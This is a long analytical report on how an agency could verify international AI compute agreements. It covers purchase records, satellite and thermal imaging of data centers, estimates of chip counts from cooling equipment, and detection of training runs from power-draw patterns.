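A rack-scale AI server is a cabinet that works as one machine. Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, for example, holds 72 Blackwell chips, needs liquid cooling and draws around 120 kilowatts. Almost any buyer of one is building an AI data center, so even for an order as small as sixty cabinets, the agency only has to ask whether the buyer declared the data center.

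High-bandwidth memory shows that someone is making AI chips, but not where the chips will go. It also loses its value as evidence once a chipmaker has a stockpile. According to IFP, Huawei had nearly six months to build one because plans for the American controls leaked. Packaging equipment is a weaker sign because it is also used for other products and one machine works for years.

Combinations of purchases can help, but agencies can easily overrate them. Any ordinary data center needs transformers, chillers and generators, so orders for the three are not independent. If each had a likelihood ratio of 5, the combined ratio may be little more than 5, rather than the 125 they would have if they were independent. A combination is much stronger evidence when it includes something ordinary data centers don't buy, such as 24 fast links per server or cooling for 120-kilowatt cabinets.

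A mismatch between a purchase and the buyer's explanation can be just as useful. Baker cites Syria, whose atomic energy agency bought large quantities of the mineral barite between 2002 and 2006. The barite by itself would have proved almost nothing, but Syria told the IAEA it was for shielding hospital radiation rooms, while the shipping documents listed its use as acid filtration. The Syrian agency then stopped deliveries after the destruction of a building at Dair Alzour, where the IAEA concluded that Syria had very likely been building a secret reactor.

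States can avoid part of this problem by agreement. Under the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran had to report a wide range of nuclear-relevant purchases to an oversight body. Under a rule like that, an unreported purchase is a violation whatever the goods are for, so the agency doesn't have to prove their purpose.

### Iraq's aluminum tubes

In 2001 American intelligence learned that Iraq was trying to buy 60,000 high-strength aluminum tubes, and authorities in Jordan seized a shipment. The CIA concluded that Iraq wanted them as rotors for centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich uranium. The National Intelligence Estimate of October 2002, a joint assessment by US intelligence agencies, presented the tubes as compelling evidence that Iraq was rebuilding its nuclear weapons program.

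Centrifuge experts at the Department of Energy disagreed. The tubes had the same 81-millimetre diameter as an artillery rocket that Iraq had made for years, and their walls were thicker than a centrifuge rotor needs. The State Department's intelligence bureau added that the quantity was very large and that Iraq had made unusually little effort to hide the purchase. After the invasion, the American-led Iraq Survey Group concluded that the tubes were meant for rockets.

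Besides the tubes, the 2002 estimate relied on purchases of magnets, balancing machines and machine tools, all of which have ordinary industrial uses. Analysts who already believed that the tubes were for centrifuges readily assumed that the other goods were too. An agency that suspects a secret cluster could make the same mistake with chillers and switches, so it should ask how often an innocent buyer would place the same set of orders.

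The comparison with Iraq fails in two ways. Engineers could tell a rocket casing from a rotor by its dimensions, but no measurement of a server can show whether it is for permitted or prohibited training. But a rule that only limits the number of chips would make the agency's job easier than it was in Iraq, because the chips' purpose wouldn't matter.

### The Soviet biological weapons program

The Soviet Union signed the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, then greatly expanded the program the treaty banned. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization that also made vaccines and medicines and eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Fermenters that grow bacteria for a vaccine can also grow them for a weapon, so the equipment had a plausible civilian explanation.

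American satellites photographed suspicious Soviet buildings, but the images could not show what was being produced inside. After anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed at least 66 people, Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Western experts argued about the cause for more than a decade. The strongest evidence came in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute in Leningrad, defected to Britain and described the biological weapons program. President Boris Yeltsin acknowledged the program in 1992.

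Biopreparat had a large workforce, yet it took about 15 years for a senior insider to come forward, which is a poor precedent for relying on whistleblowers. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) rates the effectiveness of whistleblower programs as unclear because it depends on how many accomplices there are and how loyal they remain.

A large AI cluster should be easier to find than a biological weapons laboratory, because it needs a steady supply of scarce parts and a 10 MW power connection. A biological program can grow its bacteria from a small sample and needs neither. The difference is smaller for a cluster of a few dozen chips inside a university or hospital, because the institution would have an innocent reason for every item it bought.

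## Finding large data centers from space and from the power grid

A data center that draws 10 MW must remove about 10 MW of heat, and most of the cooling equipment is outdoors. So are most backup generators and, in many countries, the transformers. The building itself looks much like a warehouse, so analysts searching satellite images pay close attention to the machinery around it.

It makes more sense for them to scan a country on free, coarse images first, and get images sharp enough to show this machinery only for the places that look promising. Repeatedly buying sharp images of a whole country would cost too much. Commercial images cost from about $15 to several hundred dollars per square kilometre, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* (2026). China covers about 9.6 million square kilometres, so a single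 set of images would cost around $144 million even at the lowest price. A government with its own reconnaissance satellites doesn't pay by the square kilometre, but it also needs those satellites for other targets.

### From cleared land to cooling units

Europe's Sentinel-2 satellites provide free images of most land about every five days, weather permitting. Each pixel covers 10 by 10 metres, which is detailed enough to show that builders have cleared a field. *Quantifying Vegetation Loss Around the Largest U.S. Data Centers* (Janosov) bases its measurements on these images. The Center for Progressive Reform (CPR 2026), a non-profit, wrote software that downloads Sentinel-2 images of a data center on two dates for comparison. An intelligence agency can make the same comparison across a whole province.

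Cleared land could become almost anything, so the agency then watches for the building. Data halls tend to be the largest structures on their site, with flat, pale roofs. A building of that size with only trucks and loading areas around it is probably a warehouse. Sentinel-2 shows large roofs, but a 10 MW hall of 2,000 square metres would fill only 20 pixels.

At this point the agency needs images with pixels of 50 centimetres or less. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which documents its survey of AI data centers, gives three features that in combination distinguish them from warehouses and factories:

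- cooling equipment around the building or on its roof, usually rectangular units with fans on top;
- backup generators, which are long boxes in a row beside the building, without fans;
- a substation, which in the United States is usually a grey slab with transformers and cables.

Cooling towers are much easier to see in satellite images than air-cooled chillers. The towers at Google's data center in Omaha have fans 5.5 metres across, which span 11 pixels in an image with 50-centimetre resolution. Air-cooled chillers have many fans, but these are much smaller, and analysts can usually make them out only at a resolution of 30 centimetres or finer.

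| Images | Pixel size | What they show | What they miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentinel-2 | 10 m | Cleared land, new roads, large roofs | Cooling units and generators |
| Commercial | 50 cm | Cooling towers, rows of generators, open substations | Most chiller fans |
| Sharpest commercial | 30 cm or finer | Number of fans on each chiller | Everything indoors |
| SatVu thermal | 3.5 m | Which large pieces of equipment are warm | What the computers are doing |

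Each of the three features is common by itself, since hospitals have generators and factories have substations. A feature can be stronger evidence of a data center when it is unusual for a building of that size. Koopmanschap and Barten cite US government figures showing that 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones. A row of cooling towers beside a 2,000-square-metre building is therefore worth examining more closely.

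Analysts who have learned from American sites will make mistakes elsewhere. In China, a rectangular building often encloses the substation, although cables still come out. Substations in the United Arab Emirates may also be indoors because of the heat. An analyst can follow power lines to such a building unless the last stretch runs underground.

Amazon's standard data centers are hard to identify even in the United States because they have no obvious fans outside. Epoch AI says one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium chips, though it expects this design to become less practical as chips draw more power. Until then, a rule that requires all three features would miss some sites whose owners are not hiding anything, while a looser rule would flag more factories.

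An agency that watches a site from the start can get a long warning, because most data centers take 18 to 30 months from concept to commissioning, according to the Federation of American Scientists. But for much of that time only earthworks and steel framing are visible, and the cooling units that identify the site as a data center arrive near the end.

Some builders skip land clearing and hall construction by using an existing building. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, installed its Colossus supercomputer in a former appliance factory in Memphis. An agency that looked only for new construction would have missed the project until new power and cooling equipment appeared outside.

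### What heat adds

Ordinary images show that a site has chillers, but not whether they are running. Thermal cameras can help because they record the infrared radiation that warm surfaces emit, and they work at night, when the sun isn't heating the roofs. A 10 MW hall of 2,000 square metres gives off 5 kilowatts per square metre of floor, roughly five times the intensity of midday sunlight, and most of that heat leaves through the cooling equipment.

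The difficulty has been low resolution. The US government's Landsat satellites, whose images are free, have thermal pixels about 100 metres across. SatVu, a British company, sells thermal images with 3.5-metre pixels, about 800 of which fit into one of Landsat's. "We can see a vehicle, they can see a building," its chief executive said in The National's *Heat-tracking satellite can see inside conflict zone buildings* (2026). Despite that headline, the camera measures only the temperature of outside surfaces, from which analysts infer what is happening inside.

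In December 2025, SatVu (2025) released an image of a large computing site in Rockdale, Texas. SatVu says the heat from the rooftop chillers, transformers and electrical yards shows which parts of the site are active. A company executive told Payload that such images can also show when a data center first turns on its air conditioning (*SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2*). That would help a monitoring agency estimate when the data center began operating.

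But the site in Rockdale is a bitcoin mine. Its computers guess numbers to earn cryptocurrency, and they need power and cooling much as AI chips do. SatVu's best-known picture of a data center therefore shows a site that an analyst could easily mistake for an AI data center.

The Rockdale image has other weaknesses as evidence that satellites could find unknown data centers. SatVu chose a site it already knew, and its announcement does not compare the image with measured power use. The image came from the company's archive because the camera on its first satellite, HotSat-1, had failed in 2023 after about six months.

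Its successor, HotSat-2, went into orbit on 30 March 2026 and began commercial operations at the end of June, according to SatNews' *SatVu Initiates Commercial Operations for HotSat-2 Thermal Satellite* (2026). SlashGear's *This UK Satellite's Thermal Camera Raises Major Privacy Concerns* reports that it recorded heat at a Cuban oil refinery two days before the authorities announced activity there. This is encouraging for early detection, but a refinery's flames and furnaces are easier to detect than a data center's chillers.

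The best-documented case that doesn't come from a satellite company is in Uruguay. Reporting published by the Pulitzer Center used 25 years of satellite images to show that a data center in Pando, owned by the state telecoms company Antel, creates a heat island visible from space. The reporters already knew where the data center was. Roofs and asphalt also make an area warmer than the fields they replace, so a heat island can reveal a large development but not its purpose.

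How a building's heat changes over a day may be more useful than how strong it is. A data center that runs around the clock should give off fairly steady heat, whereas an office warms up when people arrive. An agency would need images from several times of day to see this difference. SatVu hopes to eventually offer 20 passes a day, but it had one working satellite in mid-2026.

Nobody seems to have published a test, on a large set of sites, of how well thermal images distinguish data centers from ordinary factories, so the method's error rate is unknown. Governments may know more. The National reports that the United States is thought to have powerful thermal satellites whose images it shares only with its Five Eyes partners (Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand).

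### A flat load on the grid

Electricity records can reveal a data center whose machinery satellites can't see. An office uses most of its power during working hours, while a busy data center draws nearly the same amount at three in the morning as at three in the afternoon. Analysts can express this as a load factor:

**load factor = average load ÷ peak load**

A load factor (average load divided by peak load) close to 1 means that power use is nearly constant. A data center with a 10 MW peak and a load factor of 0.9 uses about 79,000 megawatt-hours a year. An office building with the same peak might use half as much.

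To detect a data center from its electricity use, a monitoring agency would need readings from a single substation or customer. In a province that uses 500 million megawatt-hours a year, a 10 MW data center would account for about 0.016 percent of consumption, far too little to notice in published totals. Even a 1,000 MW campus would account for only 1.6 percent, about as much as consumption grows in a few months in a fast-growing economy.

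Koopmanschap and Barten point out that getting detailed records normally requires the utility's cooperation. In a rival state, the utility may belong to the government under suspicion. An outside agency would then have to rely on leaked or intercepted records, or on what it can see of the power lines. A site that generates its own electricity does not appear in the utility's records, although its generators may be visible and give off heat.

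Even perfect records would leave many candidate sites, because aluminium smelters, paper mills, chemical plants and chip factories also run around the clock. So do telecoms exchanges and refrigerated warehouses, though most of these are smaller. The 137 American cryptocurrency mines mentioned earlier have an average capacity of 75 MW, and some reach 500 MW. Together they could power about ten million H100s if the owners replaced the mining machines.

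Several American cryptocurrency mining companies have begun to host AI computing, since they already have land and a large grid connection. An agency that correctly identifies a site as a mine therefore has to check it again later. China banned cryptocurrency mining in 2021, so analysts should find fewer mines there, though some still operate.

Backup generators help distinguish data centers from cryptocurrency mines. Miners lose only a little income when the power fails, so they rarely buy many generators, while most data centers have rows of them. This difference may be shrinking. Epoch AI notes that a data center's backup capacity is sometimes much lower than its peak power, and that this is increasingly true of the largest AI sites.

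Heat and electricity records are still worth combining with ordinary images, since each can rule out different candidates. A cold-storage warehouse, for instance, may draw power steadily but have no large substation. The combination helps less with a mine, which, like a data center, can have a substation, fans, heat and a steady load.

### How much of the world's computing has a known address

Epoch AI has carried out the largest public survey of AI data centers. It estimates that, as of 3 December 2026, the sites in its database hold 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent interval of 30 to 79 percent. It gets this share by comparing the sites' capacity with the total from its database of chip sales. The interval is wide because both capacity figures are estimates.

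The 15 percent that Koopmanschap and Barten cite is Epoch AI's figure for November 2025, as 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* reported at the time, and is now out of date. The world's stock of chips has grown a great deal since then, so the amount without a published address may have grown too. If the stock is now around 50 million H100-equivalents, as the growth in sales suggests, the 54 percent without a published address is 27 million, compared with about 17 million a year ago.

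Most of these chips are probably just uncatalogued. Epoch AI focuses on large sites that began operating in 2024 or later, most of which are in the United States. It says many sites below 100 MW could add up to a significant amount of computing.

The survey's coverage is also weaker evidence of what satellites can find than it seems, because Epoch AI usually finds sites through company announcements, news reports, other databases and social media, then uses images to confirm and measure them. American permits are especially useful, since a data center with diesel generators normally needs an air quality permit that lists the generators.

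Epoch AI found one Amazon site by combining a news report with images of the area. The report said that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi. Epoch AI's researchers searched images of the county, noticed a large area of cleared land, and compared the buildings there with an Amazon data center they had already identified in Indiana. They only had to search about 1,900 square kilometres, roughly one five-thousandth of the area of China. They also knew who the builder was and what its buildings looked like, which an agency looking for a secret government project might not know.

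Data centers are often close together because builders want the same power lines and fibre cables, so searching near a known site can reveal others. While looking for Meta's Prometheus data center in New Albany, Ohio, Epoch AI came across new sites belonging to Amazon and Microsoft. An agency should therefore search around declared sites as well as in undeveloped areas.

An agency monitoring China would have fewer permits and company reports to work from, but it could use existing lists of data centers. Strider and SCSP's *China AI Infrastructure Surge Report* (2025) cites a Chinese research institute with government ties that counted more than 250 AI data centers built or announced in China by mid-2024. Such lists give analysts examples of what Chinese sites look like and show how many legitimate sites a search will turn up.

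### Ajman and Colossus

In a narrower study, the Federation of American Scientists examined whether images can be used to check a company's claims about a known site. One of the study's two cases is a data center in Ajman, United Arab Emirates. Its developer, Khazna, announced 20 halls of 5 MW each on a footprint of 100,000 square metres.

| Date | What Khazna announced | What the images showed |
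|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Nothing yet | Two fenced construction yards |
| October 2024 | Work had begun, operation by the third quarter of 2025 | Outline of the site and disturbed ground, on a free 10-metre image |
| April 2025 | Steel structures complete, initial phase due in December 2026 | Foundations still unfinished on 3 April |
| August 2025 | | Steel nearing completion, with bare foundation in the east |

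The October announcement was accurate, but the April one was about four months early. According to the study, Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures". Khazna's revised opening date fits the images much better than the original one.

The May image shows two construction yards on the site five months before Khazna announced anything. But a housing development was going up next door, so without the later announcement, an analyst would have had little reason to suspect a data center.

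The other case is Colossus, where the local utility had published the capacities of two substations, 8 MW and 150 MW. A later satellite image showed a third substation about the same size as the larger one, which suggested another 150 MW. In May 2025, the utility said that xAI had asked for an additional 150 MW and that a new substation was under construction, which supports the estimate. The estimate was possible only because the utility had already published the capacity of a similar substation nearby.

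According to the Federation of American Scientists, xAI had permission for 15 temporary gas turbines at Colossus, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. Residents complained, and the company began to remove the extra ones. A satellite image from October showed 12 turbines, within the limit of 15 permanent ones that regulators had approved by then.

This closely resembles a monitoring agency's work because it compares a declared number with a count from above. But it was an easy case, because the turbines were outdoors, the limit was public and residents already knew the site. The photographs came from an aircraft, which a rival state could keep out of its airspace, though according to the study, satellites could also have counted the turbines.

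Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz, who research computing power and AI policy, argued in late 2024 that satellite images have limited value for tracking the spread of computing power. According to the study, they reasoned that images make it hard to determine the number of chips, their type and how much power they use. The Federation of American Scientists replies that images can still verify visible infrastructure and construction and support broad estimates of capacity.

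Both sides are right, because Heim and Pilz's objection mainly concerns what is inside a building, while the reply mainly concerns whether the building exists and how far along it is. Neither shows that an analyst could find an unreported site. The study itself says that finding even very large data centers from scratch may not be feasible, because their buildings can look too generic and vary so much between companies and countries. It describes automatic detection as mostly conceptual for now.

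### An automatic search

Automatic detection has been tried at least once. In 2025 Joshua Clymer, an AI safety researcher, published a program that classifies satellite images of buildings as data centers or something else. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it found every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four below 10 MW. Those four had capacities of 3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW, and one of the two smallest was a university cluster.

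This result is the basis for the claim that satellites reliably find data centers above 10 MW. That threshold fits the physics fairly well, because large cooling towers make economic sense only above 5 to 10 MW. But Koopmanschap and Barten don't report how many large sites were in the sample or what share of ordinary buildings the classifier wrongly flagged.

The sample size matters because a perfect score on a small test proves little. If a classifier really finds a share *p* of all large sites, its chance of finding every one of *n* test sites is:

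**chance of a perfect score = pⁿ**

A classifier that finds only 74 percent of large sites would still find all 10 in the test about one time in twenty. A classifier with a 90 percent detection rate would have about the same chance of a perfect score on 30 large sites, as would one with a 97 percent rate on 100. The four missed small sites are just as inconclusive, because a classifier that finds half of all small sites would miss all four about 6 percent of the time.

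An agency could improve on this test without the monitored state's cooperation by running the classifier on that state's known data centers and counting how many it detects. The result would probably overstate how well the classifier finds hidden data centers, since known sites tend to be larger and nobody has tried to hide them.

### A few hidden sites among thousands of buildings

The missing false-alarm rate is the more serious gap, because ordinary buildings vastly outnumber hidden data centers. Suppose a country has 10,000 large industrial buildings, five of which are undeclared data centers. A classifier that finds all five and correctly rejects 99 percent of the others (a specificity of 99 percent) would still wrongly flag about 100 buildings.

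**false alarms = 9,995 × 0.01 ≈ 100**

**chance that an alarm is right = 5 ÷ (5 + 100) ≈ 5 percent**

So about 20 of every 21 alarms are false, even though the classifier labels 99 percent of the buildings correctly. The table shows how the result changes with the number of buildings and the specificity, again assuming five hidden sites and no misses.

| Buildings searched | Specificity | False alarms | Chance that an alarm is right |
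|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99 percent | 10 | 33 percent |
| 10,000 | 95 percent | 500 | 1 percent |
| 10,000 | 99 percent | 100 | 5 percent |
| 10,000 | 99.9 percent | 10 | 33 percent |
| 100,000 | 99 percent | 1,000 | 0.5 percent |

Lawful data centers make this worse, because the classifier is supposed to flag them. If the country has 250 of them in addition to the 10,000 buildings, the search produces 355 alarms, and only 1.4 percent are hidden sites. The agency can cross off lawful data centers and cryptocurrency mines only if it has a list of them, so a state's declarations make satellites more useful.

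Pilz and Heim estimated in 2023, with 70 percent confidence, that there were between 335 and 1,325 data centers above 10 MW worldwide. They thought this was probably too low, because their data left out some companies' private data centers and some Chinese sites. The industry has also grown quickly since then. If nobody knows even roughly how many lawful sites exist, finding an unfamiliar one is only weak evidence of a violation.

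False alarms are cheap to check at first. Recent high-resolution images cost from hundreds to several thousand dollars each, so at $3,000 apiece the agency could buy one of each of the 105 candidates for about $315,000. Many would turn out to be warehouses or factories that the classifier mistook for data centers. A government can easily afford this, and it could afford to check several times as many candidates.

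False alarms are hardest to rule out when they still look like data centers up close. Suppose a search flags 5 hidden data centers and 100 false alarms, and analysts with high-resolution images and thermal data can reject 95 percent of the false alarms but wrongly reject 10 percent of the real sites. On average, 4.5 hidden data centers and 5 false alarms remain, so almost half of the remaining candidates are real. But if 40 of the false alarms are cryptocurrency mines that pass every test, and analysts reject 95 percent of the other 60, then 43 false alarms remain and the chance that a candidate is real drops to about 9 percent.

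Baker and colleagues say that satellite and infrared images would help most when combined with inspections of suspect sites. An inspector could settle many of those 47 or 48 cases by looking at the machines inside. An agency without the right to inspect needs purchase records, intercepted messages or an insider for each case.

The agency could also search only for recent construction. If a tenth of the 10,000 buildings are less than three years old, the classifier produces about 10 false alarms instead of 100. If all five hidden sites are among these newer buildings, one alarm in three is correct. But the agency would miss any data center in an older building, such as the factory that became Colossus.

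## Estimating a site's computing power and whether it is training a model

Once an agency is fairly sure that a building is a data center, it needs to know how many chips the building holds and what they are doing. Satellite images help a good deal in estimating the number of chips, because the cooling equipment outside shows how much heat the owner expects to remove. They are much less useful for determining what the chips are doing. The best evidence for that comes from sensors inside the building, which an outside agency doesn't have.

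### From cooling towers to chips

Epoch AI fitted a statistical model to the specifications of hundreds of cooling products. The model estimates how much heat a unit can remove from its type, the number and diameter of its fans, and the floor space it covers. Two divisions then turn heat into chips:

**IT power = cooling capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead**

**number of chips = IT power ÷ (power per chip × server and network overhead)**

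IT power is the electricity the computers use, excluding cooling and lighting. The cooling overhead is slightly above 1 because the cooling units also remove heat from power supplies and lights. It must be smaller than the ratio of the whole site's peak power to its IT power, which Epoch AI puts at 1.2 for companies such as Google and 1.4 for most others.

The server and network overhead covers everything in the racks except the AI chips. Epoch AI derives a value of 1.74 from Nvidia's GB200 NVL72, the 72-chip cabinet described earlier. At a typical site, the AI chips therefore get about 41 percent of the peak power (1 ÷ 1.74 ÷ 1.4).

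One of Google's buildings in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. The model gives about 30 MW per tower, or 210.5 MW for the building. A permit lists the towers' capacity as 144,480 gallons of water a minute. By industry convention, three gallons a minute correspond to one ton of cooling, which for a cooling tower is 4,396 watts:

**144,480 ÷ 3 × 4,396 W ≈ 211.7 MW**

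The two figures differ by less than 1 percent.

Google uses its own TPU chips in Omaha, so this example assumes a hypothetical Nvidia site with the same seven towers. With a cooling overhead factor of 1.1, the site would have about 191 MW of IT power. Each chip in a GB200 NVL72 draws up to 1,200 watts, or 2,088 watts after multiplying by an overhead factor of 1.74. The site could therefore hold about 92,000 of these chips, equivalent to roughly 210,000 H100s.

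### How large the error is

Epoch AI calculates that 80 percent of its IT power estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. For the hypothetical site, that means 137 to 268 MW, or 65,000 to 128,000 chips. If the errors follow a lognormal curve and overestimates are as likely as underestimates, covering 95 percent of cases requires a factor of about 1.7.

Even this may be optimistic, because Epoch AI tuned the model on reference data from known sites, and its error is probably larger at unfamiliar ones. Based on the product specifications alone, the cooling capacity could be twice or half the model's figure, depending on the equipment's operating conditions.

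The Omaha permit confirms the cooling capacity but not the IT power. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* (September 2026) puts each building's IT power at only 79 MW and does not explain why this is so far below the cooling capacity. Google may have installed spare towers, or sized the towers for hotter chips that it plans to add later. An agency that applied the formula to such a building with the same overhead of 1.1 would overestimate its IT power by a factor of 2.4.

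The type of chip matters at least as much. Epoch AI gives the same power figure for all three finished buildings in Omaha, but its running total implies about 40,000 H100-equivalents in the first, 48,000 in the second and 111,000 in the third, because it assumes they contain different chips. When it has no direct information about a building's chips, it looks at which ones the owner was acquiring about three months before the building opened.

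The table shows how much computing power 191 MW of IT power could support with different chips. The Huawei row uses the ratio of computing power to IT power in Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (November 2026), which estimates that a site in Inner Mongolia has 170 MW of IT power and 81,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 row uses the power per chip that CoreWeave's disclosures imply.

| Chips assumed | IT power per H100-equivalent | H100-equivalents in 191 MW |
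|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910B and 910C | 2,100 W | 91,000 |
| Nvidia H100 | 1,470 W | 130,000 |
| Nvidia B200 | 910 W | 210,000 |
| Google chips in Omaha's third building | 710 W | 270,000 |

A limit of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, or about 100,000 H100s, falls inside this range. The same building could comply with the limit or exceed it nearly threefold, depending on which chips it contains, and satellites can't see the chips. This is a serious problem in China, where a data center might contain Huawei's chips, licensed Nvidia chips or smuggled ones. If the site in Inner Mongolia held B200s, its 170 MW would support about 187,000 H100-equivalents instead of 81,000.

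Errors matter less when an agency adds up many sites, as it does in chip accounting. For ten sites of equal size with independent errors, the error in the total shrinks from a factor of 1.4 to about 11 percent in either direction. But a wrong assumption about chip type or spare cooling would probably skew all ten estimates the same way, so those errors would not cancel.

### Misread and missing cooling

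Epoch AI initially mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin for evaporative towers. Its tower model gave 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. A tower evaporates water, so each of its fans can remove far more heat than a fan that only blows air over dry coils.

Epoch AI caught the mistake because the answer was absurd, but a twofold error might have looked plausible. An agency can check each estimate against the building's floor area, although racks vary so much in power that this check catches only gross errors.

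Epoch AI's cooling model gives no estimate for Amazon's standard buildings, which have no obvious fans outside, so an analyst has to rely on substations, backup generators or documents.

Combining several kinds of evidence gives a much better estimate than using cooling alone. For the Stargate site in Abilene, Texas, which OpenAI uses, Epoch AI had six estimates of the total power per building, ranging from 139 to 190 MW, and settled on 147 MW. But some of those estimates came from direct reports of the site's power, which a secret government site would not publish.

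### Why training power rises and falls

Cooling equipment indicates only how much computing a site could do, and analysts often have to infer even when the site opened. For example, Epoch AI lists Omaha's third building as operational from the end of June 2026 because little construction work remained in mid-May. To tell whether the chips are training a model, an agency would need to see how their power use changes from second to second.

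In a large training run, thousands of chips each process a different part of the data, then combine their results and update the model. As *A Hierarchical Semi-Markov Load Model for AI Data Centers* (2026) explains, every chip must finish its share of a step before any chip can start the next, so the chips switch between computing and waiting at the same time. The site's power use therefore rises and falls with each step, which often takes about a second.

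The size of the swing depends on how much the chips slow down while they exchange data. *EasyRider* (2026), which proposes a new power supply for AI racks, describes an H100's power falling by 80 percent almost instantly. If 50,000 H100s did this together, their power draw would drop by 28 MW. *Forced Oscillations in Power Systems Induced by Data Centers Hosting AI Workloads* (2026) describes swings of similar size, tens of megawatts, that repeat every 1 to 20 seconds. It also describes faster ripples, 5 to 30 times a second, during the high-power phase.

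Larger sites can have larger swings in power. *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026) cites swings of up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds. According to *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026), power can change by tens to hundreds of megawatts per second when a training run starts, saves its progress or recovers from a fault.

These figures are less reliable than they appear because operators rarely publish measurements of a whole site. Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, built a mathematical model of training power from published research and public data sets because measurements from next-generation data centers were not available. In their model, power falls by about 30 percent in each pause, which for 50,000 H100s would be a swing of about 10 MW instead of 28 MW.

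Inference, or running a finished model for its users, has no comparable rhythm. Requests arrive at random and take different amounts of work, so the servers do not all speed up and slow down together. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) says that training causes repeated power fluctuations across a whole facility and that inference does not.

Over hours, training draws steady power, while inference draws variable power. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) says that training keeps thousands of chips at or near their rated power for days to months, while power use for inference rises and falls with requests. An operator can unintentionally reduce this difference, for example by giving idle inference servers other work at night.

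Training and inference also differ in peak power, but only slightly. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of cloud data centers in which training peaked within about 3 percent of the equipment's maximum power and inference within about 21 percent. For equipment rated at 100 MW, those peaks would be about 97 MW and 79 MW. An agency that knows the site's capacity only to within a factor of 1.4 could not tell the two apart.

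### What smooths the load

Large swings in power draw can damage equipment and destabilize the grid, so data center operators have good reason to remove them. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) lists software changes, power smoothing in the chips and energy storage in the racks as ways to do this. Before connecting a new site, grid operators can also limit how much its load may oscillate.

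This equipment could make the training rhythm very hard to see from outside. With the power supply proposed in *EasyRider*, an 80 percent drop in a rack's power draw appears on the grid as a gradual change over tens of seconds. A one-second cycle would nearly vanish, though the start and end of a long run might still show as slower ramps.

A smooth power load is therefore poor evidence that a site isn't training a model, and it isn't suspicious either. The power rhythm of training may also become rarer at lawful sites as grid rules tighten, leaving an agency with fewer examples to learn from.

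### Experiments with chip counters, probes and meters

In 2026, several groups tested whether a monitor can recognize training from electrical measurements. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used nine counters built into Nvidia chips, including those for power, temperature and memory use. Their program identified training with about 98 percent accuracy from one reading per second. But the operator controls the software that reads the counters, so it could falsify the readings.

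In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) avoided that weakness by clamping a current probe around the power cables of a single H200, a successor to the H100. They recorded 930 five-second samples from 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their program sorted the samples into training, inference and non-AI work with 97 percent accuracy, including on models it had not seen. The most recognizable part of training was the update of the model's parameters, when the chip mostly waits for its memory and draws less power.

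In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) used the same kind of probe to monitor for undeclared work. The monitor learns the pattern of current drawn by the operator's declared work, rather than what training looks like, and raises an alarm when the current doesn't match. It detected all 188 test episodes of training hidden among declared inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The method needs reliable recordings of the declared work, which require access to the operator's chips. With a faulty set of recordings, the monitor missed every episode and gave no sign of a problem.

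Each of the two probe studies used a single chip, which does not have to wait for thousands of others. The signals they detected may not be detectable in the combined power draw of a whole site, where the rhythm shared by its chips matters more.

Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for that rhythm in the supply of a simulated data center. Its frequency drifts, because one slow or overheated chip delays all the others. They therefore used a method from sonar and gravitational-wave research that follows a moving tone:

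1. The program divides five minutes of readings into overlapping frames of 16 seconds.
2. For each frame, it calculates how strong the fluctuations are at each frequency between 0.3 and 1.7 cycles per second.
3. It finds the path from frame to frame that stays on the strongest frequencies without large jumps, and scores that path.

**score = average over frames of [ln(strength on the path ÷ median strength) − penalty for jumps]**

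A score above a set threshold counts as training. When the operator did not try to hide the run, the method detected at least 96 percent of training runs, with false alarms in 1 percent of five-minute windows. It needed at least two readings a second, and detection fell to 33 percent with only one. An ordinary electricity meter that records an average every 15 minutes would not work, because each reading would average over about 900 training steps.

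With a false alarm rate of 1 percent per five-minute window, a site that never trains would trigger about three alarms a day, because a day has 288 windows. Kimpson and colleagues therefore also combined the results from a whole day, which reduced the target false alarm rate to 0.1 percent per run.

| Study | Sensor and position | Result | Tested on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Counters inside the chip | 98 percent accuracy | Nine types of Nvidia chip |
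| Gargiulo and Kulp | Probe on the chip's power cables | 97 percent accuracy | One H200 |
| Kimpson | Probe on the chip's power cables | 188 of 188 hidden episodes | One H200 |
| Kimpson and colleagues | Meter on the site's power supply | At least 96 percent of runs | Simulated data only |

Kimpson and colleagues' result is the only one from a sensor outside the computer hall, and the only one not based on real measurements. They based their simulation of training on Ko and Zhu's model, but had to devise the simulation of inference themselves and did not check it against recorded data. They also warn that the method detects a rhythm, not training itself. A large batch of inference jobs or a chip's own power controller can produce a similar rhythm.

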